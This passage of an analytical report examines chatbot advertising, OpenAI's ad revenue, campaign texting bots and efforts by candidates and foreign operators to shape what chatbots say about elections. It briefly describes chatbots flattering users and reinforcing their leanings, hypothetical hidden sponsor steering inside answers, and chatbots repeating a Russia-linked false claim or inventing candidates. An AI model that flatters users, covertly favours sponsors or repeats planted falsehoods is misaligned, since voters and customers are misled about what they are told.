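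Claude is only one chatbot, and Americans most often ask it about work and study. Comparable figures for ChatGPT would be more useful because many of the stories about voters involve it.

### The argument that the fears are overstated

Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford who studies AI and news, has argued against alarm in two essays. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), he accepts the experimental results and calls persuasiveness the easy part. He says that getting people's attention is difficult and that changing an established view is harder still.

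In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon summarises an argument made with Sacha Altay that AI's influence on elections will probably remain limited because political beliefs are hard to change, people are wary of political messages, and every message competes with many others. Simon adds that participants in the big British experiments were paid for their attention, and that users will learn to discount what chatbots tell them, as they already do with politicians and newspapers they dislike.

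The later field experiment supports much of this. Even with payments, a favourable topic and two changes to the platform, the researchers struggled to get their message across. Other writers had reached similar conclusions before it was published. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, mainly argues that this advantage probably doesn't extend outside the lab. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to the technology, but sees no evidence that it works in practice.

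The lack of evidence for stealth persuasion is only a weak argument that it isn't happening. If it shifted an election result by one point, nobody could tell, because turnout, the economy and the candidates all shift results by more. Testing for it took an experiment with thousands of people, and even that gave an uncertain answer. Linch also thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity, which is a reason for caution about both reassuring and alarming conclusions.

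Limited attention is a strong obstacle for a campaign that has to advertise its chatbot, but a weaker one when the voter starts the conversation. Adam Johnson, for example, spent hours of his evening talking to ChatGPT. Deeply held beliefs also don't protect people from a slanted answer about a county judge, and people can't discount an answer for a sponsor's influence if they don't know there is a sponsor.

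A chatbot might also influence voters without changing their minds. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that reinforces a person's existing leanings, leaving them more confident but not better informed. Johnson called ChatGPT a people pleaser. Counting switched votes would not detect this effect, though it could matter to a campaign that mainly wants its supporters to turn out.

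Simon worries more about trust. If people come to believe that politicians use AI to meddle with elections, they may trust elections less even if the meddling has no effect. The field experiment weakly supports the idea that steering makes people suspicious, since participants in the stealth group found the assistant more biased. It didn't measure whether they also thought less of politics.

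## Why advertisers take up chatbots, and what slows them

Advertisers have taken up chatbots about as quickly as Rogoff expected, but most of what they openly buy is labelled ads beside the answers. ChatGPT had no ads until February 2026, and by early December its ad sales were running at $3 billion a year. That is still less than 1 percent of what advertisers spend online, and there is little public evidence that the ads pay for themselves.

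### Why a chatbot appeals to advertisers

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) presents ChatGPT ads as a way to reach people who are still deciding, and who explain what they want, what matters to them and what limits they face. Someone who types "vacuum dog hair" into a search engine might also tell a chatbot that they live in a small flat and have a budget of $250. Knowing that budget would help companies selling cheaper vacuums compete with the maker of a $300 model.

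Visitors who arrive from a chatbot seem to be good customers. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Kaiser and Schulze followed 973 online shops for a year and found that visitors from ChatGPT's unpaid links bought more often, and brought in more money per visit, than visitors from paid ads on social media. This doesn't show that ChatGPT persuaded them, because someone using a chatbot to compare vacuum cleaners was probably already closer to buying than someone browsing social media.

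Conversations are also cheap to run. In April 2023, Schneier on Security's *Just Wait Until Trump Is a Chatbot* put the price of processing about 800 words at pennies. The campaign chatbot that Chen and colleagues tested cost about 5 cents per conversation, which a shop assistant on $15 an hour earns in 12 seconds.

Advertisers can also measure some of the results. OpenAI offers a "pixel", a piece of code on the advertiser's website that reports what visitors do after clicking an ad. In most campaigns, advertisers now either pay per click or have OpenAI's system aim for an outcome such as a sale. Those who pay per click pay nothing for people who ignore the ad.

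Competition also pushes advertisers toward chatbots. If ChatGPT recommends a $300 vacuum cleaner, a rival can buy the ad space below the recommendation, so the vacuum's maker may buy it first. Agencies and consultants have used this fear to sell chatbot advertising. In August, the marketing newsletter Acceler8 warned against the "be first" pitch.

OpenAI itself has a strong reason to sell ads, because it needs the money. *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (OpenAI) reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and the company has to pay for the computing behind every free answer. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's expectations. The company expects to burn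 $45 billion in cash this year. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts its operating loss for the last quarter at $13.5 billion. OpenAI still has about $130 billion, so it isn't about to run out, but it plans to go public in 2027 and will want to show investors that its business is growing.

### The precedent of 1994

Rogoff based his prediction on the early history of online advertising. In 1994, 44 percent of the people who saw a banner ad for AT&T clicked on it. Yahoo began selling banner ads a year later and soon created the first keyword ad, which appeared when someone searched for a particular word. Advertising on mobile phones followed in the early 2000s.

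The companies selling ads moved quickly, but most of the money came much later. Battelle (2026) notes in *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* that digital advertising received less than 5 percent of corporate marketing budgets in 2001, seven years after the AT&T banner, and only about 6 percent in 2006. Its share of ad spending is now over 70 percent. This precedent supports Rogoff's prediction that some advertisers will try a new medium at once, but it gives no reason to expect most of them to move their budgets within a few years.

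Many of the 44 percent who clicked probably did so out of curiosity, because hardly anyone had seen a banner ad before. Rogoff's examples are also all formats that succeeded, and a fair test would include the ones that advertisers tried and dropped. AT&T's banner was plainly an ad, so its success is weak evidence that advertisers will pay for hidden influence.

ChatGPT's ads have grown faster than Google's and Facebook's did at the start. Battelle estimated in September that they would bring in about $500 million in their first full year. In inflation-adjusted dollars, Google made $169 million in the first year of AdWords, its system for selling keyword ads, and Facebook made $80 million in the first year of ads in its news feed.

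But Google and Facebook grew up while advertisers were moving their money from print and television to the internet. Battelle points out that this move is over. Google and Meta now take more than half of digital ad spending, and Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple together take 63 percent. OpenAI has to win business from companies with more data and experience. It did start with some advantages that Google and Facebook lacked when they began, including hundreds of millions of users, and advertisers who already knew how to buy online ads.

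### From last resort to $3 billion a year

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising a "last resort". Late that year OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was considering an advertising model but had "no active plans", according to the marketing firm Primer.

OpenAI's preparations for ads became visible in 2025. *How Black Friday and Cyber Monday could ‘fast track’ OpenAI’s ad plan* (McCoy, 2025) describes how OpenAI hired Fidji Simo, the former head of the grocery delivery company Instacart, to run its applications, and then introduced a way to buy products inside ChatGPT. In November, Simo still said the shopping service had to be excellent before OpenAI would consider ads. The company announced ads two months later, and on 9 February 2026 it began showing them to adults in the United States on the free plan or Go, which costs $8 a month.

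The first buyers of ChatGPT ads were large companies. eMarketer's *ChatGPT ads debut as agencies test influence over clicks* lists Target, Ford and Audible among them, along with the agency groups Omnicom, Dentsu and WPP, which buy ads for many brands. Advertisers committed at least $200,000 and paid about $60 per thousand views, closer to the price of premium streaming television ads than of search ads. eMarketer judged that advertisers were buying more for influence and reach than for proven performance.

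In May OpenAI opened a self-service ad system. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) described it as especially useful to businesses that couldn't afford a big agency. In September OpenAI connected its ads to Shopify, which runs online shops, and HubSpot, which manages customer records. That month it also began testing sponsored agents.

| Date in 2026 | Ad revenue, annualised | Advertisers |
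|---|---|---|
| Late March | Over $100 million | More than 600 |
| End of August | $1 billion | About 20,000 |
| 21 October | – | Over 100,000 since launch |
| Before the holiday season | $2 billion | – |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | – |

The March figures come from Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch*, and the last two revenue figures from EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

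An annualised figure projects the revenue of a recent period over a full year. The $3 billion rate followed a spike on one of the busiest shopping days, and EconoTimes notes that nobody knows yet whether it will last. It is also much higher than what OpenAI will earn from ads in 2026. If revenue rose steadily between the dates in the table and stays at the $3 billion rate through December, the total for the year will be about $0.9 billion. That is more than Battelle expected but little more than a third of OpenAI's $2.5 billion target.

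The number of advertisers is similarly hard to interpret. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* presents the October figure as an increase from 20,000 to 100,000 in under two months. But the figure in OpenAI's announcement includes every advertiser that has run a campaign since February, including any that tried the ads once and stopped.

The typical buyer has become smaller. Annualized revenue per advertiser fell from about $167,000 in March to $50,000 in August. A small shop can now run a trial for very little money, so a large number of advertisers is weak evidence that the ads work.

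### How large this is beside other advertising

In the third quarter of 2025, Google earned $74 billion from ads, Meta $50 billion and Amazon $18 billion, according to the newsletter The Keyword. At that pace, the three companies together would earn about $568 billion a year from ads. ChatGPT's current annual rate of ad revenue is about half of 1 percent of that.

Forecasts of the size of chatbot advertising vary widely. Axios (2026) reports that WPP Media calls generative AI search ads the fastest-growing ad format in history and projects $100 billion a year worldwide by 2030, with much of the money going to OpenAI and Google. WPP buys ads in ChatGPT for its clients, so it stands to gain from enthusiasm about them. Acceler8 cites an eMarketer estimate of only $5.41 billion for the whole chatbot advertising market. The two forecasts probably cover different things, since much of Google's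 AI advertising appears in its search results rather than in a chatbot.

OpenAI wants its ad business to reach $100 billion by 2030. Battelle calculates that even if the business grew as fast as Google's did in its first five years, it would fall $67 billion short. But sceptics have been wrong too. An analyst quoted by Acceler8 thought OpenAI was on course for roughly 10 percent of its first-year forecast, and autumn sales have since passed that estimate.

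### What the other providers do

Google shows its existing ads in AI Overviews, so a company that buys ordinary search ads may appear beside a generated summary without choosing to advertise with AI. Google's separate Gemini app had no ads when Fortune (2026) looked at the company's plans in January. Later that month, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said there were "no plans" to add them, according to *OpenAI Flips the Switch*.

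In February 2023, eight months before Rogoff's essay, **Microsoft** said that adding a language model to its Bing search engine would create new value for advertisers. Its Copilot chatbot shows ads below the answer and selects them using the whole conversation in that session. An "ad voice" introduces each ad by explaining how it relates to the conversation.

**Meta** has disclosed no paid placement in the replies of its chatbot, Meta AI, but it says it may use people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see across its platforms. Someone who asks Meta AI about dog hair could later see an ad for a vacuum cleaner on Instagram, and nothing in the original chat would show the connection. Rogoff objected to the same practice at Snapchat, which was the starting point for his three stages.

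Perplexity, an AI search company, lets users buy products in its app but says that advertisers can't pay to appear in its related-products listings. Anthropic has gone further and promised that Claude will have no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers and no product placements that users didn't ask for. It announced in a commercial that ads were coming to AI but not to Claude. Anthropic can afford this more easily than OpenAI because it has done particularly well at selling its models to businesses.

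The details about Copilot, Meta AI, Perplexity and Claude describe the companies' published positions in May 2026.

### Whether the ads pay

MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion rate, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they saw no results from ChatGPT ads. These complaints aren't a representative sample, and agencies that profit from the ads may prefer to keep quiet about it. But OpenAI's published evidence is no better, because it cites two examples that OpenAI chose itself. In these examples, one online shop earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days, and one technology partner said more than 80 percent of its traffic from the ads came from new customers.

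An advertiser can lose money even when its ads are credited with sales worth three times their cost. Suppose the vacuum maker spends $1,000 on ads, and OpenAI's tools attribute ten sales at $300 each to them. If the maker earns $90 on each machine before paying for advertising, it earns $900 and loses $100 overall. If four of the ten buyers would have bought anyway, the ads produced only six sales, which earned the maker $540, so its loss on the ads is $460.

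That last problem is especially serious in a chatbot, because the ad appears to people who are already choosing a vacuum cleaner, and the answer above it may have recommended the same machine for free. The maker could measure the ad's effect by hiding it from a random group of the people who would otherwise see it and comparing sales between the two groups. OpenAI doesn't say that either of its examples comes from such a test.

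Revenue growth suggests that at least some advertisers are satisfied, since those who buy through self-service can stop at any time. But revenue could also grow if new advertisers try the ads while earlier ones leave. The number who return after their first campaign would help show which is happening, but OpenAI's August announcement doesn't include it.

### What lost trust would cost

At the December rate, OpenAI earns about $2.50 a year in ad revenue per weekly user, or $250 per hundred users. A Go subscriber pays $96 a year. If ads drove away three of those hundred users who would otherwise have subscribed to Go, OpenAI would lose $288 in subscriptions, more than the ads brought in. The comparison is rough, because some people may also upgrade to a more expensive plan to avoid the ads, but it shows why a provider that depends on subscriptions would be careful about annoying users with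 ads.

In March OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads. In August it said that these measures remained strong. It didn't explain in either statement how it measures trust, and there seem to be no independent figures. Polls in which people say that ads would damage a chatbot's credibility don't settle the question either, because people often keep using services whose ads they dislike.

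Users who mind ChatGPT's ads can switch to Claude, pay for ChatGPT Plus, or stay on the free plan and turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. People who pay to avoid ads are probably better off than average, so advertisers lose some of the customers they most want to reach.

### What advertisers are actually buying

Rogoff predicted that "a dark corner of the advertising world" would exploit any manipulative power that chatbots turned out to have. Growth so far has come from Target, Ford and many smaller businesses buying labeled ads. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, which reviewed the market in May, identified no publicly documented system that openly auctioned places inside a chatbot's generated text.

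ChatGPT's ad revenue is evidence that advertisers want to reach people who are making decisions, but not that they are buying manipulation. Paying for a visible ad is different from paying a supposedly impartial adviser to favour a product, although a labelled ad can still mislead people and a sponsored agent can press them to buy.

Respectable advertisers also have reasons to avoid secret promotion. They would have little control over what the chatbot claimed about their products, and a false claim could lead to refunds or a lawsuit. If the arrangement became public, customers might blame the brand as well as the provider.

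A less careful company might accept those risks because hidden promotion had such a large effect in the Princeton book experiment. Outsiders would also have trouble discovering a secret deal, so the lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that none exist.

Advertisers can already influence chatbots' answers without an advertising label by writing web pages that chatbots are likely to find and use. This practice, called generative engine optimisation, resembles what companies have long done to rank higher in search results.

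### Pressure to move into the answers

Users can easily skip an ad below an answer, but a recommendation inside the answer is part of what they came to read. A provider that needs more money therefore has a reason to move promotion into the answer.

A chatbot could steer users toward what advertisers sell without mentioning any product. The Center for Humane Technology (2025), a group that campaigns on the social effects of technology, imagines a 22-year-old who asks a chatbot how to impress people at her first job interview. The chatbot starts by telling her to think about her clothes. This might be sensible advice, or it might be there because clothing shops bring in more ad revenue than career counsellors. Even if every ad in the conversation were labelled, she would have no way to tell which.

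Researchers have designed ways to sell influence over the text of a chatbot's answers. In one design, advertisers bid to influence each word or piece of a word as the model generates it. In another, they bid for a place in each passage of the answer. No provider is publicly known to use either.

The large providers have changed their ads in smaller ways:

- **More space for ads.** OpenAI is testing placements that hold several advertisers, which MarTech notes will increase the amount of advertising it can sell. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, the company has also left open the possibility of putting ads on more of its paid plans, though it says it will always offer one without ads.
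- **More wording written by AI.** Copilot's ad voice and the introductions that OpenAI's system writes both connect the ad to the user's conversation. The model now writes part of the advertising, although not the answer above it.
- **More conversation with the advertiser.** In January Digiday was already asking whether brands would compete to have their own agents answer users' questions inside ChatGPT. OpenAI began testing sponsored agents eight months later.

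The last change in particular has commercial pressure behind it. eMarketer's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT* describes a similar format that the advertising company Smartly runs on Meta's platforms, where clicking an ad opens a chat with a shopping agent. Smartly says this produces five times as many sales as Meta's basic ads. Smartly sells the format, and the figure would need a randomised comparison to be convincing, but advertisers who believe it will ask for more of these ads.

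In August OpenAI also said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. In advertising, "native" usually means that an ad takes the form of the material around it, so the phrase could refer to promotion inside an answer. It could equally refer to the sponsored agents OpenAI announced 16 days later, which would be labeled and appear in a separate conversation.

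These changes make ads more numerous or more like a conversation, but none hides the sponsor. Altman called ads a "last resort" in 2024, and a little over two years later OpenAI had a global ad business, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on its current intentions. Still, Altman was only describing a preference, whereas OpenAI has repeatedly promised its users that ads will not influence answers. Breaking that promise would risk its subscriptions as well as its ads.

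A smaller company would have less to lose. An online shop with its own assistant, or a little-known chatbot app that is running out of money, could add a paid preference to its system prompt and attract much less attention than OpenAI would. Rogoff's prediction about advertisers would come true if even a few such companies found willing sponsors, and they would be difficult to detect from the largest providers' revenue.

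## Why campaigns take up chatbots, and what slows them

American political campaigns have taken up AI quickly, but mostly for office work. Far fewer let a chatbot talk to voters. In the 2026 midterms, those chatbots usually worked by text message, and the available figures suggest about one conversation for every hundred texts. No public test shows that these conversations won votes. Campaigns have also started trying to change what ChatGPT and other general-purpose chatbots say about their candidates. This approach doesn't depend on voters answering texts.

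### What a campaign gains

Campaigns wanted conversations with voters long before they could automate them. Schneier on Security's *AI and Voter Engagement* quotes Thomas Gensemer of Blue State Digital, a firm that worked for Barack Obama, predicting that people would expect "a two-way relationship". But campaigns have difficulty finding enough staff for these conversations. According to NJBIZ's *Campaign texting now routine; managing responses is not*, one round of texts can bring in hundreds or thousands of replies in a short time, and teams struggle to keep track of the questions and requests to stop texting.

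A chatbot can answer every voter who texts a campaign. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Tom Carroll, co-founder of the AI texting company Convos, calls its assistant "the greatest volunteer you've ever had" and says it replies within 30 seconds in any language.

The campaign also learns what voters think from their replies, which it can't do from a television ad. If a voter texts about the tram's noise at night, the campaign knows what worries him. Carroll told Deseret News (2026) that Convos gives its clients detailed information on the most common questions, concerns and frustrations. Few voters reply, and they probably aren't typical, so an ordinary poll would be a better guide to the electorate's views. The replies are more useful for following up with the people who sent them.

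Low cost matters most to candidates who can't afford staff. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI", and he has drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people don't want. His campaign still used AI chatbots to text voters. He called this probably the campaign's most complicated decision, but hoped it would help people feel heard. A candidate who expects to lose an ordinary campaign also risks less by experimenting.

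Outsiders elsewhere have made the same choice. In Tokyo's 2024 election for governor, the engineer Takahiro Anno had an AI version of himself answer thousands of voters' questions online, and he finished fifth.

### Buying on belief

Campaigns may also buy a tool because they believe it works, whether or not it does. Cambridge Analytica told its clients it could infer voters' personalities from their data and choose messages to match. It worked with Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and Brad Parscale, who ran that campaign's digital strategy, later claimed he "pretty much used Facebook to get Trump elected", according to ABC News' *What to know about Trump strategist's embrace of AI to help conservatives*.

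Winning an election is good publicity for everyone who worked on the campaign, but it doesn't show which of their methods helped. Britain's data protection regulator investigated Cambridge Analytica and concluded in 2020 that its methods were mostly standard ones. The regulator thought the firm's personality predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside its training data, and found signs that some staff doubted the company's sales claims. Nobody has shown that the firm changed the result in 2016, and the small effects of political ads and microtargeting described earlier make a large effect unlikely.

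The company still found buyers, and chatbots could too. In a May 2026 survey of 68 campaign professionals, 74 percent thought AI would be essential for staying competitive within one or two election cycles. Katie Harbath, a former Meta executive who helped run the survey, described Democrats asking why they weren't using AI if the right was. A campaign that thinks this way fears falling behind more than wasting money, so it will buy the tool without waiting for proof that it works.

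Harbath also compares AI with negative ads, which voters say they dislike but politicians keep using "because they work". But when Coppock and colleagues tested ads from 2016, attack ads did about as well as positive ones, so campaigns may be overrating negative ads too.

### One exchange, from first text to stored data

The best-documented use of a persuasive campaign chatbot was in Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election. Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned group, hired Convos to promote the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, in texts to voters it had classed as undecided.

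A client starts by supplying material such as a candidate's biography, policies and events, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. In Wisconsin, the material included Taylor's voting record as a state legislator and practical details about the election. Carroll said the assistant used only data from Defend Our Courts. That limit should make it less likely to invent things, but it also means voters get only one side's material.

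Voters then get a first text. One read "Got any questions about (Chris Taylor's) record and why it matters?", according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). It identified the sender as a virtual assistant and invited replies at any time before the vote. Campaigns & Elections describes the AI agent sending these first texts, but Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends them and the AI takes over when somebody answers.

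Suppose a voter texts back to ask how Taylor voted on school funding. The assistant finds the answer in its material and sends a short reply within half a minute. The voter can ask something else right away or days later, because the number works for the rest of the campaign. If he says he has had enough, the system is supposed to recognise this and stop.

The campaign's side now has the voter's phone number, his question and anything else he wrote. NPR reports that such bots gather data on what each voter wants from their representatives, and that campaigns use this data to shape later messages. Harbath's newsletter, Anchor Change, describes one way this could work. In a system that progressive groups are building, a canvasser records a voice memo after visiting a house. An AI agent transcribes it, tags the issues the voter raised, drafts a follow-up in the candidate's voice and places it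 in the campaign's texting tool. A text exchange makes this even easier, because the voter has already typed out his concerns.

This resembles the first stage of Rogoff's scenario, in which a chatbot draws information out of a person and someone later uses it to influence him. Recipients of the Wisconsin text were told that it came from a virtual assistant, but a voter in a quick exchange about schools may not realise that what he says could shape the next message he gets.

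### Few people reply

More than 1.1 million people in Wisconsin received the texts, and over 10,000, or about 0.9 percent, responded. Another company, Vector Political, told NPR in July that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or 0.8 to 1.2 percent of the texts sent. Its partner Marty Santalucia said that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. These figures may be consistent if the company sends each person several texts or doesn't count every reply as a conversation.

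Defend Our Courts hasn't said how many votes it thinks the assistant won. If one conversation in 20 gained a vote, as Chen and colleagues assumed for their policy chatbot, 10,000 conversations would have gained 500 votes. At an assumed 3 cents per text, reaching 1.1 million people would have cost about $33,000, or $66 per vote. That figure excludes the software fee and is close to the $74 per supporter that Chen and colleagues estimated for unpaid invitations on Meta.

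Even the figure of 500 is a guess. Voters often know little about judicial candidates, which should make them easier to persuade, but texting is a poor medium for chatbot persuasion. In the experiments, chatbots gained much of their advantage by writing long messages full of facts. Carroll says the era of the long political text is over, and Convos advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Taylor won by a large margin, so the assistant almost certainly didn't decide the election.

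### Answering questions, raising money and persuading

Using a chatbot to tell voters where to vote is different from using one to change their vote, and evidence about one use doesn't apply to the other. In practice, the two can overlap. Defend Our Courts said that its assistant helped voters "make an informed decision", but it targeted undecided voters with messages supporting Taylor.

Fundraising is easier to measure, because a campaign can count the money. *Democratic Campaigns Expand Use of AI Tools for Outreach and Fundraising* cites a 2023 experiment by the nonprofit Tech for Campaigns in which AI-written fundraising emails raised 3.5 times as much per hour of work. Time savings alone could explain that gain. If a staff member takes an hour to write an email that raises $700, but only 17 minutes to produce one with AI that raises the same amount, the return per hour goes up about 3.5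 times while donors behave exactly as before. The result is a good reason for a small campaign to use AI, but it is weak evidence about persuasion.

Campaigns mostly use AI to save labour in this way. In the survey of 68 professionals, 65 percent used AI for research and 59 percent for drafting text. Only 18 percent, about 12 people, used it for chatbots or automated replies to voters, and that figure includes bots that only answer practical questions.

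### How many campaigns use AI

The Washington Post found 39 congressional candidates who reported paying for an OpenAI subscription during the 2026 election cycle, according to Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). Two said they had used it for advertising. About 30 political action committees and parties also reported payments. The Republican National Committee spent the most, roughly $9,700, a tiny sum for a national party.

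These records show that campaigns use AI, but not that they run persuasive chatbots, since a campaign could equally use a subscription for help with a press release. The records also omit much of this use, because a consultant or staff member may pay for the tool and many campaigns use other companies' models. Wilson told the Post that campaigns mostly use AI to write emails, ad copy and scripts, and that no one wants to announce it.

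The texting companies give a better idea of how many campaigns let a chatbot talk to voters. Convos, one of several sellers, worked on 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped to work on more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that target.

### The difference between the parties

The American Association of Political Consultants surveyed 213 of its members in March 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting*. The Republicans among them used AI more and felt better about it.

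| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for work at least daily | 49% | 64% |
| Use a custom AI tool built for politics | 3% | 14% |
| Expect AI's future effect on campaigns to be positive | 27% | 59% |
| Expect it to be negative | 43% | 21% |

With roughly 96 consultants from each party, the Democrats' lag in daily use is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. The difference in attitudes is much clearer. Daily use had risen by about 20 percentage points in both parties since the spring of 2025.

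Wilson thinks that two common objections to AI, its environmental cost and its threat to jobs and unions, matter more to Democrats. The Democratic Party has also had trouble agreeing on how to use AI. In June 2024, the Texarkana Gazette (2024) reported a dispute among the party's national committees over AI guidance, and the campaign committees never adopted the guidelines.

Even so, several of the best-known efforts to reach voters through chatbots in 2026 came from the left, including the Wisconsin texts and Parsi's campaign. Republicans may have similar projects that they keep quiet. It is also unclear from the surveys which companies each party depends on. In the AAPC survey, 77 percent of Democrats and 67 percent of Republicans used ChatGPT. In the survey two months later, 43 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans did, but those figures are rough because the survey covered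 only 68 professionals.

### Changing what other chatbots say

A voter who ignores campaign texts may still ask ChatGPT about the candidates. Cameron Hickey, who heads the nonprofit National Conference on Citizenship, says about 25 percent of eligible voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote. This gives campaigns a reason to try to influence the sources chatbots use.

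The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running in a primary for Missouri's state legislature. Chatbots had only basic facts about him. CampSight, a tool from the progressive group Run for Something Action Fund, found that his website and his presence on Wikipedia and Ballotpedia, an online election guide, were too thin. Lloyd then published questions and answers about himself. Before he did, a chatbot recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, when asked whom to support in the primary, citing her focus on small businesses. Afterwards it favoured Lloyd.

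Lloyd's new page may well have caused this, but a chatbot can give different answers to the same question on different days. To confirm the cause, someone would have to ask the question many times before and after the change, and do the same for candidates who had changed nothing. The article also doesn't show that any voter acted on the new answer.

Some of this work makes chatbots more accurate. When voters asked about a seat on the board of the Denver area's transit district, chatbots often didn't recognise it as a real office. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that one candidate got Ballotpedia profiles for himself and his opponents so that the site would list the race, and this helped his opponents as much as it helped him.

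A Texas firm called Visigent prepared a more extensive plan for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Reuters obtained the firm's presentation, which, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, proposed hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots, paid placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and content on YouTube and Reddit. The firm would track the chatbots' answers and keep altering the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. Visigent argued that campaigns had to compete to become "the recommendation inside the AI answer". Fees for such work run from hundreds of dollars a month for monitoring to tens of thousands when the work includes consulting and advertising. Minogue's campaign didn't respond to Reuters, so it isn't clear whether it bought the plan.

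One person can have a surprisingly large influence on which sources chatbots cite. Ben Torres Ezrick used AI to build the Ballot Brief, a website designed to shape chatbots' answers about the election. In tests by the Washington Post, ChatGPT cited it in 22 percent of its answers to election questions and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 percent, according to *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026). Claude at first relied on nonprofits' established voter guides but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests. These citations don't prove that the site determined the answers, but they do show that a chatbot may treat a page one man made to influence it as equal to a nonprofit's guide.

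Changes to a source can also show up in chatbot answers quickly. Caucus AI, a company that studies how voters use AI, found that new text on Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes. A campaign could therefore respond to an opponent's attack the same afternoon, and someone could spread a lie just as quickly.

The results are still unpredictable. Beth Simone Noveck, a professor at Northeastern University, told the Times that even people who master some of the techniques will find the process hard to control. Chatbots also make many mistakes when no one is trying to manipulate them. Before Scotland's parliamentary election in May 2026, the British think tank Demos found that more than a third of AI answers about the vote were inaccurate. Some chatbots invented candidates or financial scandals. Scottish parties therefore had a reason to check chatbots' answers even if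 they didn't want to manipulate anyone.

By the standard proposed earlier, a candidate can publish accurate information under his own name without manipulating anyone. A campaign does manipulate voters if it spreads one-sided material through an apparently neutral source, because voters who ask a general chatbot expect an impartial answer.

### Covert operations

Foreign operators have the same opportunity. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by Jessica Brandt, describes the video as linked to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its false claims. The article argues that a chatbot can lend such a claim more credibility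 than any social media post.

That is plausible, since a voter may discount an anonymous video but trust an assistant she uses every day. Rogoff thought that chatbots would let someone influence people without having to spread false material, but here the chatbots helped to spread it. No one knows how many people saw the repeated claims or believed them.

Covert operators have also used chatbots. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert operations, originating in Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models for tasks such as writing and translating comments and articles. OpenAI saw no sign that this had meaningfully increased their audience. A provider can only report the operations it catches, so the more skilful ones may go unreported.

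### What holds campaigns back

Many voters are already tired of political texts, even before chatbots send them any. Stefanie Party of Cleveland told NPR that she sometimes got five a day and felt "super, super annoyed". She said she would have no idea who was behind an AI that claimed to give her good information. Apple has added features that can filter unwanted texts out of a phone's main inbox. Jessica Alter, chair of Tech for Campaigns, says political texting worked until campaigns overused it, and she doubts that AI should "rescue channels that people already hate".

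Convos hopes that a real conversation will annoy people less than a block of text with a link. Its co-founder Andrew Missey says some people reply more readily when they know they are texting an AI, though he calls this evidence anecdotal.

Campaigns fear chatbot errors more than most shops would. An online shop can give a refund if its chatbot gets a warranty wrong, but a candidate can't easily take back a false claim made in their name a week before an election. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which provides technology to progressive campaigns, also warns that people can lead chatbots into saying "some pretty horrific things". In the AAPC survey, 66 percent of consultants had run into problems with the accuracy or reliability of AI tools.

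Candidates also fear how voters will react if they find out. Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* reports that 59 percent of the 68 professionals surveyed were at least somewhat concerned about a backlash, yet only 12 percent always disclosed AI use in material for voters. Santalucia says that Vector Political's clients avoid publicity partly because they don't know how the public will react. Some consultants expect campaigns to leave AI-made ads to outside groups, as they already do with negative ones. In Wisconsin an outside group ran the chatbot, and Taylor's campaign said it couldn't control what such groups did.

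Consultants had practical concerns from the start. In 2023, Campaigns & Elections' *Political Consultants Embrace AI, But Will Clients Pay for It?* described these concerns, including the risk of building a business on a model whose provider might forbid political use. OpenAI had just tightened its rules and acted against FiscalNote, a political technology company.

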